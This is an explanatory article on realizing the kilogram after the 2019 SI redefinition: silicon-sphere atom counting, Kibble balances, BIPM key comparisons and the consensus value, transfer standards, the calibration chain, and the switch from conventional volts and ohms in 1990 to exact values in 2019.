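N = 8V / a³

An optical interferometer measures the sphere's diameter in many directions, and the mean diameter gives the volume. To find the lattice parameter, metrologists measure the plane spacing with the X-ray interferometer already described for the metre, then multiply that spacing by √8 to get the edge of the cube. They cannot do this on the sphere itself, so Andreas and colleagues had the interferometer cut from the same crystal, using material between two spheres.

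For a sphere with a diameter of 93.7 mm, V is about 4.3074 × 10⁻⁴ m³. With a lattice parameter of 543.1 picometres, a³ is about 1.6019 × 10⁻²⁸ m³, and

N = 8 × 4.3074 × 10⁻⁴ / (1.6019 × 10⁻²⁸) ≈ 2.151 × 10²⁵ atoms

The next step is the mass of a single atom. Physicists can measure the ratio of h to an atom's mass, for example from the speed at which the atom recoils when it absorbs a photon. For silicon-28, the ratio is about 1.4263 × 10⁻⁸ m²/s. Dividing the fixed value of h by it gives 4.6457 × 10⁻²⁶ kg, and the mass of the sphere is

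2.151 × 10²⁵ × 4.6457 × 10⁻²⁶ kg ≈ 0.9993 kg

The result falls short of a kilogram mainly because the diameter is rounded to a tenth of a millimetre. A sphere of exactly 1 kg is about 0.02 mm wider.

A formula in the OIML Bulletin (2026) reaches the atom's mass by way of the electron:

m_sphere = (2R∞h / cα²) × (A_r(Si) / A_r(e)) × (8V / a³)

R∞ is the Rydberg constant, which physicists know very precisely from the spectrum of hydrogen, and α is the fine-structure constant. The first bracket is the mass of the electron. A_r(Si) and A_r(e) are the relative atomic masses of silicon-28 and the electron, and a silicon-28 atom is about 50,999 times as heavy as an electron. Physicists know this combination of constants to better than one part in 10⁹, so the difficulty is in the sphere.

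### Correcting for a real sphere

The simple formula describes a perfect crystal of pure silicon-28 with nothing on its surface, and a real sphere needs several corrections.

Natural silicon is a mixture of three isotopes with different masses. The average mass of an atom in this mixture is hard to determine accurately enough to realize the kilogram, so Andreas and colleagues used a crystal highly enriched in silicon-28. The crystal still contains small amounts of the other two isotopes. If one atom in 20,000 were silicon-29, the sphere would be about 1.8 milligrams heavier than the formula predicts for pure silicon-28, so laboratories have to measure the proportions of the isotopes and use the average mass.

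The surface is more troublesome. Silicon oxidizes in air, and water and carbon compounds stick to the oxide. *Progress on accurate measurement of the Planck constant* (2014) describes a model with four layers: carbon contamination, water, metal compounds and oxide. Azuma, Barat and colleagues (2015), in *Improved measurement results for the Avogadro constant using a 28Si-enriched crystal*, had two spheres reworked to remove the metal. The other layers remain, so laboratories estimate their mass by shining X-rays or polarized light on the surface, then add it to the mass of the silicon core.

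Some sites in the crystal are empty, and others hold a foreign atom, such as carbon. The metrologists measure the concentrations of these defects and correct the mass for them. In principle, they should also subtract the mass equivalent of the atoms' binding energy, but BIPM puts this at about 2 parts in 10¹⁰, or 0.2 micrograms, and ignores it.

The sphere and its lattice expand together as they warm, so the two measurements must also refer to the same temperature. A difference of a thousandth of a degree makes the calculated mass wrong by about 8 micrograms.

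### What limits the silicon method

Measuring the spheres' volume was the main difficulty in the early work with enriched silicon. A sphere's volume depends on the cube of its diameter, so knowing it to one part in 10⁸ requires knowing the average diameter to within about 0.3 nanometres, hardly more than the distance between neighbouring atoms. Andreas and colleagues published a result with a relative uncertainty of 3.0 × 10⁻⁸. *Precision measurements of the Planck and Avogadro constants* (2013) gives the volume's contribution as 2.9 × 10⁻⁸, nearly all of the total. Weighing the spheres against platinum-iridium standards added an uncertainty of less than 5 micrograms. Azuma and colleagues reduced the total to 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ with the reworked spheres and better instruments.

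In the latest comparison, Japan's national metrology institute claimed an uncertainty of 21 micrograms, and Germany's Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB) claimed 13.5, about the same as NIST. Both institutes remeasured only the volume and the surface, since the atomic spacing, isotopes and defects should not change with time.

The surface of the spheres has recently proved a weak point. PTB discovered that its analysis of X-ray spectra had sometimes overestimated the background and so underestimated the oxygen on the spheres. Correcting this raised the estimated mass of the surface layers by about 14 micrograms, or 18 per cent, which is slightly more than the total uncertainty PTB now claims. A similar error affected its results in the 2019 and 2021 comparisons. An uncertainty budget includes only known effects, and PTB had missed this one despite studying the spheres for many years.

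Taiwan's institute, CMS/ITRI, used PTB's values for the volume, lattice parameter, isotopes and defects of its sphere and measured only the surface layer itself. It claimed an uncertainty of 37 micrograms, much of which presumably comes from the surface measurement.

### Smaller balances

The silicon spheres weigh about a kilogram, but a Kibble balance can be built for much smaller masses. Robinson and Schlamminger (2016), in *The watt or Kibble balance*, expected the technique to work from milligrams to kilograms. *The Performance of the KIBB-g1 Tabletop Kibble Balance at NIST* (2019) reports tests at the gram level. For a 5 g mass, the largest sources of uncertainty were the electrical measurements, the magnetic profile and random scatter, each contributing 0.7 or 0.8 parts in 10⁶. For a 1 g mass, the scatter alone rose to 2.8 parts in 10⁶, or 2.8 micrograms.

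Researchers at Tsinghua University are working on a tabletop Kibble balance for 1 kg. They aim for an uncertainty of a few parts in 10⁸, which would make it as good as many national laboratories' balances (Li, Liu and colleagues, *Status of the Tsinghua Tabletop Kibble Balance*, April 2026). When they weighed a kilogram in air, the results repeated to better than one part in 10⁷ within two hours. This is encouraging, but at the time of the report they had yet to measure in vacuum and evaluate the full uncertainty. To keep the cost down, they use a commercial weighing mechanism with a modified feedback loop (*Design and Initial Test of the Weighing Unit*, 2026).

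The same group's KBmini is meant for industry. *Design of a Miniature Kibble Balance for Kilogram-Scale Mass Calibration* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) aims to calibrate weights from 1 g to 1 kg in air to accuracy class E2, one of the finest classes of commercial weights. At 1 kg, this class allows a standard uncertainty of 0.27 milligrams, around twenty times the uncertainty NIST claims. KBmini can therefore use an electronic voltage reference and resistors that other laboratories calibrate, instead of a Josephson array and a quantum Hall device.

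The tabletop Kibble balance has a 14 kg magnet, which warms up more easily than the 40 kg magnet in the group's larger balance. The current heats the coil in weighing mode but not in moving mode. In the designers' simulation, this makes the magnet about a thousandth of a degree warmer on average during weighing, which weakens its field by nearly one part in 10⁶. For a kilogram, the error is almost 1 milligram, more than three times the class E2 limit. The designers propose weighing several known masses and calculating the correction from how the error grows with the current. A primary method is not supposed to need known masses, but known ratios between the weights should be enough here. In May 2026, *Recent Advances in Tabletop Kibble Balance* added new measurements of the magnetic profile and the balance's hinge.

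Germany's PTB may be further along with small masses. Li, Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 paper that reports accuracy equivalent to class E1, the class above E2, for PTB's tabletop Planck-Balance.

### Why two methods matter

If ten laboratories build Kibble balances and get the same answer, they may still share a mistake. All of them assume, for example, that K_J is exactly 2e/h. If the true value differed by one part in 10⁷, every Kibble balance would be wrong by about 200 micrograms per kilogram, in the same direction, and comparing the balances with each other would not reveal the error.

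A silicon sphere would reveal an error involving the Josephson effect, because the atom count does not use that effect. The count also does not depend on gravity, a magnet or a moving coil. A Kibble balance does not depend on the oxide on a sphere, the isotopes in a crystal or the value of the fine-structure constant. PTB's error of 14 micrograms therefore could not have affected NIST's balance, and NIST's uncertain magnet correction could not have affected PTB's spheres. Both methods could be wrong by the same large amount only if two unrelated mistakes matched in size and direction.

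In a rough check using the results of Stock and colleagues, the average for the six Kibble balances differs from the average for the German and Japanese spheres by about 15 micrograms, when results with smaller uncertainties are given more weight. The standard uncertainty of this difference is at least 14 micrograms, so the two methods agree about as well as expected. An error of 200 micrograms in all Kibble balances would be very hard to reconcile with these figures. Individual laboratories still disagree by more than the two averages do, which is why the consensus value remains in use.

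In 2005 the two methods disagreed by nearly one part in a million. With only one method, metrologists might have missed the problem and fixed h at a worse value. The conditions proposed for the redefinition therefore included at least three independent results, one of them from silicon, with values consistent at the 95 per cent level (*The New Kilogram Definition and its Implications for High-Precision Mass Tolerance Classes*).

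The two methods are not completely independent. Both use laser interferometers to measure length, and both usually end by comparing one weight with another, often after a move between vacuum and air. The people who run them also know what answer to expect, and may search harder for mistakes when they don't get it. These shared factors seem minor compared with the differences in the physics.

Results from the same method call for more caution, especially with silicon. The Japanese sphere and one of PTB's two came from the same international project, which determined their lattice parameter, isotopic composition and defects, and the Taiwanese result relies on PTB for nearly everything except the surface. Agreement among three silicon results is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three Kibble balances, which at least have separate magnets, coils and gravity measurements.

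## From several realizations to one calibrated weight

A laboratory that realizes the kilogram ends up with a weight and a value for its mass. To find out whether two laboratories agree, somebody has to put both weights on the same balance. BIPM has done this four times, once in a 2016 pilot study before the new definition took effect and since then in three rounds of a key comparison. The mass committee lists each round as CCM.M-K8 followed by the year.

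### Bringing the weights together

Each institute uses its Kibble balance or silicon sphere to calibrate one or two of its own 1 kg weights and sends them to BIPM. Metrologists call this a star comparison because all the weights go to one central laboratory. Suppose laboratory A reports that its weight is 100 micrograms over a kilogram, and laboratory B reports that its weight is 60 micrograms over. If BIPM finds that A's weight is only 10 micrograms heavier than B's, the two realizations disagree by 30 micrograms. BIPM can detect this without knowing either weight's true mass.

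An institute can join if its standard uncertainty is below 200 micrograms and it has published a peer-reviewed description of its experiment, with some evidence that the results are reproducible.

In the latest round, BIPM used a vacuum balance that holds six weights. According to Stock and colleagues, one of BIPM's own cylinders, A0, stayed inside as a common reference for the whole month of vacuum weighings. The balance measured all 15 possible differences within each group of six, four times each. It alternated the two weights in each pair, A-B-A-B-A-B-A, so that a steady drift in the balance cancelled out. Including comparisons of a few weights in air, BIPM obtained 468 differences and used a least-squares fit to calculate one mass for each weight.

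The vacuum results had a standard uncertainty of 1.5 micrograms relative to A0, about an eighth of the smallest uncertainty any institute claimed for its realization. A disagreement of tens of micrograms therefore has to come from the institutes' experiments, or from weights whose mass changed in transit.

### The 2016 pilot study

The pilot study had two aims, which BIPM's *Technical Protocol for the Pilot Study of 1 kg mass standards* (2015) calls uniformity (the new experiments agree with each other) and continuity (they agree with the old prototype). *CCM Pilot Study of future realizations of the kilogram* (Stock, 2017) lists five participants. The national institutes of France, the United States and Canada used Kibble balances, and those of Japan and Germany used silicon spheres.

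The protocol asked for two sets of weights. Institutes calibrated the first set as directly as possible with the primary experiment, usually in vacuum. They calibrated the second set, two stainless steel weights, in air. A laboratory could do well on the first set but badly on the second if it made a mistake in transferring the calibration from its vacuum chamber to its ordinary weights.

The Planck constant h did not yet have a fixed value, so the participants all used the 2014 recommended value as if it were exact. BIPM (2018) reported good agreement among the five participants and with the prototype. The General Conference later fixed h at a value 17 parts in 10⁹ higher, which added 17 micrograms to every mass in the study. BIPM also revised the masses of its own standards by 4 micrograms, so the net correction was 13 micrograms.

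### Three rounds of results

BIPM states each institute's result as a difference from the BIPM mass scale, which BIPM's platinum-iridium working standards carry over from the old prototype. A result of −15 micrograms means the institute measures a weight as 15 micrograms lighter than BIPM does on that scale. The table gives all the results in micrograms, with standard uncertainties in brackets, from Stock and Davidson (2026), *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram*.

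| Institute and method | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPM, Kibble balance | +6.4 (49.1) | −39.1 (41.2) | −17.8 (36.1) |
| South Korea (KRISS), Kibble balance | +53.6 (107.2) | | |
| France (LNE), Kibble balance | | +47.7 (108.1) | −0.8 (36.8) |
| Switzerland (METAS), Kibble balance | | −41.5 (48.1) | −51.1 (54.1) |
| Türkiye (UME), Kibble balance | | −15.2 (58.5) | −35.9 (36.7) |
| United States (NIST), Kibble balance | −18.5 (27.0) | −15.8 (26.6) | −15.0 (13.5) |
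| Canada (NRC), Kibble balance | −3.4 (11.8) | +3.8 (11.2) | +9.5 (11.8) |
| China (NIM), joule balance | −30.5 (45.6) | +2.0 (40.6) | −32.2 (29.3) |
| Japan (NMIJ), silicon sphere | −16.6 (21.4) | −8.6 (23.4) | −21.5 (21.0) |
| Germany (PTB), silicon spheres | −39.9 (12.8) | −46.3 (14.2) | −18.5 (13.7) |
| Taiwan (CMS/ITRI), silicon sphere | | | +4.0 (37.1) |
| Reference value | −18.8 (7.5) | −15.2 (7.4) | −10.7 (6.4) |

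The reference value is a weighted average in which each result counts in proportion to 1/u², where u is its standard uncertainty. A result with a claimed uncertainty of 12 micrograms therefore counts nine times as much as one with a claimed uncertainty of 36. The average excludes the Taiwanese result because Chinese Taipei is an associate of the General Conference, not a member state.

Most results agree well with the reference value. The exceptions are those from Canada's NRC and Germany's PTB, which claimed the smallest uncertainties in the first two rounds. Their results differed by 37 micrograms in 2019, with a standard uncertainty of 17 micrograms, and by 50 micrograms in 2021, with a standard uncertainty of 18 micrograms. In 2021, both results also differed from the reference value by more than twice their uncertainty, and together they carried 71 per cent of the weight in that year's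 average. Stock, Conceição and colleagues (2023), in *CCM key comparison of kilogram realizations*, call it problematic that two conflicting results dominated the reference value.

By 2024 the gap had shrunk to 28 micrograms, again with an uncertainty of 18, so it was no longer remarkable. NRC's result was still 20.2 micrograms above the reference value, slightly more than twice its uncertainty (19.8 micrograms). PTB's result had risen by 28 micrograms since 2021. PTB had found an error in its measurement of oxygen on the spheres, and correcting it, together with a small related correction to the spheres' volume, accounts for about 15 micrograms of the rise, or just over half.

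### A worked example of disagreement

This example is invented. Three laboratories measure the same weight and report +20, −10 and −40 micrograms relative to some reference, each with a standard uncertainty of 10 micrograms. Because the uncertainties are equal, the best estimate is the plain average:

(20 − 10 − 40) / 3 = −10 micrograms

If the laboratories have judged their uncertainties correctly and made independent errors, the average has an uncertainty of 10/√3 ≈ 5.8 micrograms. To check the first assumption, one divides each laboratory's distance from the average by its uncertainty, squares the result and adds up:

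χ² = (30/10)² + (0/10)² + (−30/10)² = 9 + 0 + 9 = 18

This sum is called chi-squared. Three results compared with their own average have two degrees of freedom, so chi-squared should be about 2. A value of 18 or more would occur by chance about once in 8,000 such comparisons, so at least one of the laboratories has almost certainly missed a source of error.

If nobody can find the mistake, a common remedy is to enlarge all the uncertainties until the results fit. The factor is the square root of chi-squared divided by the degrees of freedom, √(18/2) = 3, so the uncertainty of the average grows from 5.8 to about 17 micrograms. This treats all three laboratories as equally overconfident, although two of them may be fine and the third wrong. The numbers alone aren't enough to tell which one is wrong.

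The real comparisons passed the same test. In 2021, chi-squared was 8.9 for 8 degrees of freedom, below the limit of 15.5, even though NRC and PTB were 50 micrograms apart. According to the published figures, NRC and PTB contributed about 7.7 of the 8.9. The other seven institutes contributed only 1.2 in total, when seven results would normally contribute about 7. These seven agreed much more closely than their claimed uncertainties would suggest, perhaps because those estimates were cautious, and this masked the conflict between the two most precise results. So the individual differences are worth checking even when the overall test passes.

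### Why laboratories share a consensus value

In 2017, the mass committee looked at the eight measurements of h that would determine the new definition. Some of them differed by as much as four standard uncertainties. If each institute had calibrated its customers' weights from its own experiment, the size of a kilogram would have depended on the country. Based on the 2021 results, a manufacturer who sent the same weight to Canada and Germany could have received certified masses that differed by 50 micrograms, each with a claimed uncertainty of less than 15 micrograms.

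The committee therefore asked institutes with their own realization to calibrate from a common *consensus value* until the experiments agree. NIST, in the United States, follows this rule. Its Kibble balance contributes to the international average, but NIST bases the masses on its certificates on a national prototype calibrated in 2019 and adjusts them using the consensus value.

The consensus value is the plain average of the three most recent reference values, each expressed relative to BIPM's mass scale. Because that scale comes from the old prototype, the committee publishes the result as the prototype's mass.

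| In force from | Mass of the old prototype | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2019 (before the first consensus value) | 1 kg | 10 micrograms |
| 1 February 2021 | 1 kg − 2 micrograms | 20 micrograms |
| 1 March 2023 | 1 kg − 7 micrograms | 20 micrograms |
| 1 March 2026 | 1 kg − 12 micrograms | 20 micrograms |

A weight that is 50 micrograms over a kilogram on BIPM's scale is now certified as 38 micrograms over, although the weight itself hasn't changed.

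The three reference values in the latest calculation average −14.9 micrograms, but in January 2026 the committee moved the value only from −7 to −12 because it limits each change to 5 micrograms. This limit keeps the world's mass values from jumping whenever an experiment improves or a new institute joins.

The consensus value has been falling even though the reference values have been rising, from −18.8 to −15.2 to −10.7, because older, higher results drop out of the average. The first consensus value combined the old prototype, which is zero by construction, with the pilot study and the 2019 round. To get the published averages of −2 and −7, the corrected pilot study must have been about +13 micrograms. It was still in the average for 2023 but dropped out in 2026, when the 2024 result of −10.7 replaced it.

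PTB's error may also affect the three-round average, because Stock and Davidson used the 2019 and 2021 reference values as originally published. If PTB's results in those two rounds were also about 15 micrograms too low, correcting them would raise the reference values by roughly 5 and 4 micrograms, and the average would be about −11.8 micrograms. By this rough estimate, the limit on changes happened to bring the consensus value close to the corrected average.

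The next change may be small. If a fourth round gave the same result as the third, the average would be −12.2 micrograms, and BIPM also expects later adjustments to be small.

The committee chose an uncertainty of 20 micrograms as typical of a mature experiment. Statistics alone would give 4.7. BIPM's *Guide to the Consensus Value of the kilogram* (2025) adds that 20 is large enough to bring the most accurate experiments into agreement. This holds even for the worst gap so far, the 50 micrograms between NRC and PTB in 2021. If each had claimed an uncertainty of 20 micrograms, the uncertainty of their difference would have been 28, and the gap is less than twice that.

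Countries that don't have their own realization of the kilogram have to adopt the consensus value. Sej, Hantz and colleagues (2024) describe the effects on Poland's national institute. The first consensus value required no change to Polish mass values, but the institute had to increase its stated uncertainties. In 2023 it lowered its mass values by 7 micrograms and left its uncertainties unchanged. The 2026 value requires a further reduction of 5 micrograms.

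The arrangement ends when the mass committee decides that the realizations agree well enough for institutes to calibrate independently. One criterion for this decision is that at least five experiments produce consistent results in two consecutive rounds. Stock and colleagues find that every experiment that took part repeatedly was consistent across the three rounds, so this criterion seems to be met. But it is only one of several, and the committee went on to issue the 2026 value. Since 2023 the committee has planned a round every three years, which would put the next one in about 2027.

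### From vacuum to air

Most of the best realizations operate in vacuum, but nearly all other weighing happens in air. A weight changes mass when it moves between the two, because in air its surface holds a thin layer of water and other molecules, and some of that layer comes off in vacuum. Metrologists call this change *sorption*.

The effect is small and hard to predict. The institutes in the latest round estimated it at between 2 and 20 micrograms for their travelling weights, with the highest estimate for the silicon sphere. Even among platinum-iridium cylinders of the same size, the estimates ranged from 2 to nearly 12 micrograms, so the condition of the surface must matter as much as the metal. BIPM avoids most of the problem in comparisons by weighing each standard in the same environment that the sending institute used.

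When somebody does have to cross from vacuum to air, two special weights can measure the effect. BIPM's are the cylinder A0 and a stack of eight platinum-iridium disks called A18. They have nearly the same mass and volume, but the stack has 3.6 times the surface. If both gain the same mass per square centimetre, the stack gains 3.6 times as much as the cylinder, and the difference between them grows by 2.6 times the cylinder's gain. Therefore

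cylinder's gain = change in the difference / 2.6

In spring 2025, BIPM brought both weights back into air after about a month in vacuum. The stack gained 12.1 micrograms more than the cylinder, so the cylinder had gained 12.1/2.6 ≈ 4.7 micrograms. The operators added a gain of 0.9 micrograms during the month in vacuum to predict the cylinder's new mass in air. They weighed it against two working standards that had stayed outside the vacuum, and the result matched the prediction to within 1 microgram.

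The same cylinder had lost only 0.3 micrograms when it went into vacuum a month earlier. A laboratory that had measured that loss and assumed the return would reverse it would have been wrong by more than 4 micrograms. BIPM allows an uncertainty of 1 microgram for the transfer into vacuum, which seems reasonable for weights with such a well-documented history but would be too small for an arbitrary weight.

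NIST keeps a group of platinum-iridium and steel kilograms, half of them in vacuum and half in air. It compares the group to a flywheel because the weights preserve the result of the Kibble balance while the balance is not running. A transfer vehicle moves a weight from the balance to the storage chamber under vacuum. NIST has also designed a comparator that uses magnetic suspension to compare a weight in vacuum directly with one in air, but that project is on hold.

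### What makes a good transfer standard

A *transfer standard* carries a value from one laboratory to another. Above all it has to be stable, because any change on the journey looks like a disagreement between the laboratories. In the latest round, each institute compared the weights it sent with others in its own laboratory before and after the trip. Eleven of the 18 weights changed by less than about 5 micrograms, and 15 by less than 10.

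The failures were much larger. In 2021 a Swiss steel weight lost 48 micrograms for unknown reasons, and BIPM excluded it. In 2024 one of the two Chinese weights gave a result 195 micrograms away from the other. The Chinese institute found no fault in its measurements, and its checks before and after the journey showed a change of only 15 micrograms. Stock and colleagues suggest that the weight might have lost mass after it left the joule balance but before the first check, in which case the checks would have missed the loss. BIPM excluded the weight with the institute's agreement. Comparing the two weights revealed the anomaly, but a laboratory that sends only one can't make that comparison.

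For smaller changes, BIPM assumes that the weight's mass at the time of its own weighing was somewhere between the two checks at home, with every value equally likely. The best correction is then half the observed change d. A uniform spread of width d has a standard deviation of d/(2√3), and BIPM combines this with the uncertainty of the observed change, u_d:

u = √(u_d² + (d/(2√3))²)

One of the Japanese weights, for example, gained 8.9 micrograms, with an uncertainty of 2.6. The correction is 4.4 micrograms, and its uncertainty is √(2.6² + 2.57²) ≈ 3.7. This hardly affects the Japanese result, which has an uncertainty of 21 micrograms.

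A weight whose mass changes can still link realizations if the change is known. NRC used a 500-gram cylinder of gold-plated copper to link its 2024 and 2025 realizations. The two results differed by 7 micrograms. Comparisons with Canada's national standard, whose rate of drift is well known, showed that the cylinder had gained 6.4 micrograms, with an uncertainty of 2.2. Corrected for this gain, the Kibble balance's two results agreed almost exactly.

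Laboratories also need to know how handling affects a transfer standard. Under the pilot study's protocol, participants were to carry their weights by hand if possible, in separate containers, and inspect them for scratches and stains before and after the trip. Each weight travelled with photographs and a letter for airport security, and if an officer insisted on opening the container, only the person carrying it was to touch the contents, with gloves. The silicon sphere needs washing before each weighing, so PTB gave BIPM its own cleaning products and procedure. In 2022, BIPM washed and weighed the sphere three times and got the same mass to within 2 micrograms.

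Finally, the standard must behave the same way in both laboratories. PTB sends a platinum-iridium cylinder along with its sphere, and in all three rounds PTB and BIPM have disagreed about the difference in mass between the cylinder and the sphere. The discrepancy was 24 micrograms in 2019, 14 in 2021, and, before corrections for drift, 11.5 in 2024. Because it recurs, Stock and colleagues regard it as a systematic effect, but attempts in 2023 and 2024 to find the cause were inconclusive. Ordinary stability checks would not reveal this, since each laboratory gets consistent results on its own.

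### How BIPM detects drift in its own standards

Averaging the three rounds makes sense only if BIPM's mass scale stays the same between them. BIPM maintains the scale with 12 platinum-iridium cylinders. It uses three of them once every five years, after washing them, another three once a year, and the remaining six for the everyday work of calibrating other people's weights. If handling wears away metal or adds dirt, the six working cylinders change fastest. BIPM measures that change by comparing them each year with the less-used ones, then corrects their stated masses.

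A change that affected all 12 cylinders equally, regardless of use, would escape this check. The realizations can help detect such a change because they measure the cylinders against h in every round. The reference value rose by about 8 micrograms between 2019 and 2024. An unnoticed gain in mass by all the cylinders would produce such a rise, because BIPM would have assigned too low a mass to every weight it compared with them. Improvements in the experiments could also produce it, and the rise is smaller than its uncertainty of roughly 10 micrograms. Stock and Davidson allow 5 micrograms for the stability of the scale since 2019. Combining this with the 2019 reference value's uncertainty of 7.5 micrograms gives √(7.5² + 5²) = 9.0 micrograms.

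Besides these cylinders, BIPM has an ensemble of reference masses made of various materials. The pilot study first linked this ensemble to the new realizations. In 2018, BIPM said the ensemble was meant to help compare realizations, coordinate calibrations during the transition, and serve institutes without their own experiment.

### Down the chain to an industrial balance

Every weight below the primary mass standard gets its value by comparison. A national institute keeps its main reference weight, a secondary standard, in a cupboard most of the time to avoid wear. The institute uses it to calibrate *working standards*, which its staff handle every day. Staff use these to calibrate customers' weights, which are then used to check balances in factories and shops.

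The figures below are for a kilogram at each step of such a chain. The first four rows use numbers from the comparisons and the old mise en pratique. The next three are OIML upper limits for classes of commercial weights, so a good laboratory may do better. The balance in the last row is an invented example.

| Standard | What the step adds | Standard uncertainty afterwards, in micrograms |
|---|---|---|
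| Primary standard in vacuum at NIST | The Kibble balance experiment | 13 |
| Consensus value | An agreed allowance for disagreement between experiments | 20 |
| Platinum-iridium standard in air, calibrated at BIPM | About 6 for weighing and for the stability of BIPM's scale | 21 |
| National standard of stainless steel | Up to 10, mostly for air buoyancy | 23 |
| Reference weight of class E1 | Comparisons and drift | at most 83 |
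| Working weight of class E2 | Another comparison, more handling | at most 270 |
| Weight of class F1 for checking balances | The same again | at most 830 |
| Factory balance that reads in steps of 10 mg | Rounding of the display | about 3,000 |

The uncertainties add in squares, as in √(20² + 6²) ≈ 21, so the largest contribution dominates each step. The increase from 13 to 20 micrograms involves no weighing. NIST accepts it so that its customers get the same kilogram as everyone else.

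In the latest comparison, BIPM kept the buoyancy contribution for steel weights to 2.6 micrograms by weighing two one-kilogram weights of different volumes alongside the others. The difference in their apparent masses gives the density of the air. A laboratory without such a pair has to calculate the density from temperature, pressure and humidity.

The uncertainty of the consensus value soon becomes negligible further down the calibration chain. If the consensus value were perfect, the uncertainty of a class E2 weight at the limit allowed for its class would fall only from 270 to about 269 micrograms. The 5-microgram change of March 2026 is also too small for a factory to notice. It matters to national institutes and the few laboratories that calibrate the finest weights, which have to correct for it to distinguish a drifting weight from a change in the reference.

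### Has the artefact come back?

Metrologists gave up the prototype so that the kilogram would no longer depend on an object in Sèvres, but a critic could reasonably call the current arrangement a collective artefact. Every institute now calibrates from an average that a committee has adjusted. BIPM states this average as an offset from the old prototype and uses platinum-iridium cylinders to preserve it between rounds. Even a laboratory with an excellent Kibble balance may not use its own result instead.

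The metrologists reply that the cylinders store a value between rounds. They have to be stable to do this, but their mass doesn't define the kilogram. If someone dropped all 12 of them, the kilogram would stay the same size, and the institutes could calibrate a new set with their own experiments. When the prototype defined the kilogram, dropping it would have damaged the definition itself.

Unlike the prototype's mass, the consensus value can also be wrong. Since 2021 it has had a stated uncertainty and has changed twice in response to new measurements. Any institute with a qualifying experiment can contribute to it. If physicists discovered that all Kibble balances shared an error of 50 micrograms, the consensus value would need correcting, but h would still define the kilogram. BIPM presents the arrangement as temporary, to be replaced by independent realizations once they agree.

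This reply seems right about the definition, though BIPM's own guide weakens it slightly by describing the consensus value as "equal to one kilogram by definition". Taken literally, that would give the kilogram two definitions. It would also make the uncertainty of 20 micrograms meaningless, because a mass that is one kilogram by definition has no uncertainty. The consensus value is better read as the best available collective realization.

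In everyday calibration, though, the critic has a point. Limiting each change to 5 micrograms is a deliberate choice to favour stability over the latest evidence, as using an artefact would. Independence, one of the main benefits of defining the kilogram by a constant, is still available only in principle. An institute that reduced its own uncertainty to 5 micrograms today would still have to start its customers' calibrations from an uncertainty of 20 micrograms.

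## Volt, kelvin and second: when practice and definition do not match

The consensus value exists because laboratories that realize the kilogram still disagree. Electrical metrologists had almost the opposite problem in the 1980s, when their best voltage standards agreed very closely with one another but nobody knew very accurately how many volts they produced.

### Conventional volts and ohms

Until 2019 the SI defined the ampere by the magnetic force between two wires, and the volt followed from the ampere and the watt. To realize the volt, a laboratory had to weigh an electrical force, and even good experiments left a relative uncertainty of a few parts in 10⁷. Two Josephson arrays driven at the same frequency f agree to one part in 10⁹ or better. But each voltage step in an array equals f/K_J, and physicists did not know the Josephson constant K_J in SI units any better than they could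 realize the volt.

Laboratories therefore agreed on a number for K_J, though at first not all on the same number. Most used 483 594.0 GHz/V, while the United States used 483 593.420 and the Soviet Union 483 596.176. Washington and Moscow would have given the same voltage standard values that differed by nearly 6 parts in a million. From 1 January 1990, the CIPM asked everyone to use one pair of values, for the Josephson effect and for the quantum Hall effect:

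K_J-90 = 483 597.9 GHz/V and R_K-90 = 25 812.807 Ω

These values were "conventional" in the sense that laboratories treated them as exact when calibrating instruments, although everybody knew they were probably slightly wrong. The CIPM put their standard uncertainties in SI units at 4 parts in 10⁷ and 2 parts in 10⁷. Laboratories left out these uncertainties when comparing voltages or resistances, and included them only when they needed a result in SI units. A good laboratory could certify a 10-volt standard to a tenth of a microvolt in conventional volts, but the standard's uncertainty in SI volts was about 4 microvolts.

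The CIPM was careful not to call this a redefinition. The SI already determined the volt and the ohm through the kilogram, metre, second and ampere, so a separate pair of electrical units would have produced two different watts, one from V²/Ω and one from kg m² s⁻³. With today's constants it is possible to work out how far apart they were. The conventional volt was too large by 1.07 parts in 10⁷ and the conventional ohm by 0.18 parts in 10⁷, so the electrical watt was too large by

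2 × 1.07 × 10⁻⁷ − 0.18 × 10⁻⁷ = 1.96 × 10⁻⁷

If the operators of a Kibble balance had used conventional units without converting them, they would have measured a kilogram as 196 micrograms too light. That error is roughly ten times the uncertainty of the present consensus value.

The General Conference withdrew the conventional values on 20 May 2019. With h and e fixed, both constants have exact values in the SI:

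K_J = 2e/h = 483 597.848 4… GHz/V and R_K = h/e² = 25 812.807 459… Ω

The new K_J is slightly smaller than the old one, and since a voltage is a number of steps times f/K_J, the measured value of every voltage rose by 107 parts in 10⁹. Resistance values rose by 18 parts in 10⁹. A standard certified at exactly 10 V on 19 May had a value of 10.000 001 07 V the next morning. The change was far too small for bench multimeters to detect, but national institutes and owners of the best voltage references had to correct their records.

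Both steps were well within the uncertainties that the CIPM had stated three decades earlier, so its estimates were sound. Still, for 29 years the volt used in practice was based on an agreed number rather than on the definition. The evidence that this number was nearly right came from slower, less precise experiments that hardly anyone used for calibration.

### The rule of continuity

The volt jumped because the General Conference followed a rule meant to prevent jumps. When it changes a definition, it tries to keep the unit the same size, as nearly as anyone can tell. Physicists measure the new defining constant in the old unit, and the conference declares the best value exact. The uncertainty then passes to whatever the old definition had held fixed.

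For the kilogram, this meant measuring h with weights traceable to the prototype. Mass values therefore stayed the same in 2019, but the prototype's mass was no longer exact and acquired the relative uncertainty that h had before, 1.0 × 10⁻⁸. Three other quantities lost their exact values at the same time.

| Quantity with an exact value before 20 May 2019 | Value | Relative uncertainty at the change |
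|---|---|---|
| Mass of the international prototype | 1 kg | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Triple point of water | 273.16 K | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Molar mass of carbon-12 | 12 g/mol | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Magnetic constant, which the old ampere fixed | 4π × 10⁻⁷ H/m | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The SI volt also kept its size within the uncertainty of the old definition, but laboratories had been using the conventional volt of 1990 instead, so their values had to shift. The conference could have avoided this shift by choosing h and e to match the conventional values. That would have made the kilogram 196 micrograms larger, and owners of accurate weights all over the world would have had to correct their certificates. When practice has drifted away from a definition, a new definition can be continuous with one or the other but not both, so some users have to accept a change in their values.

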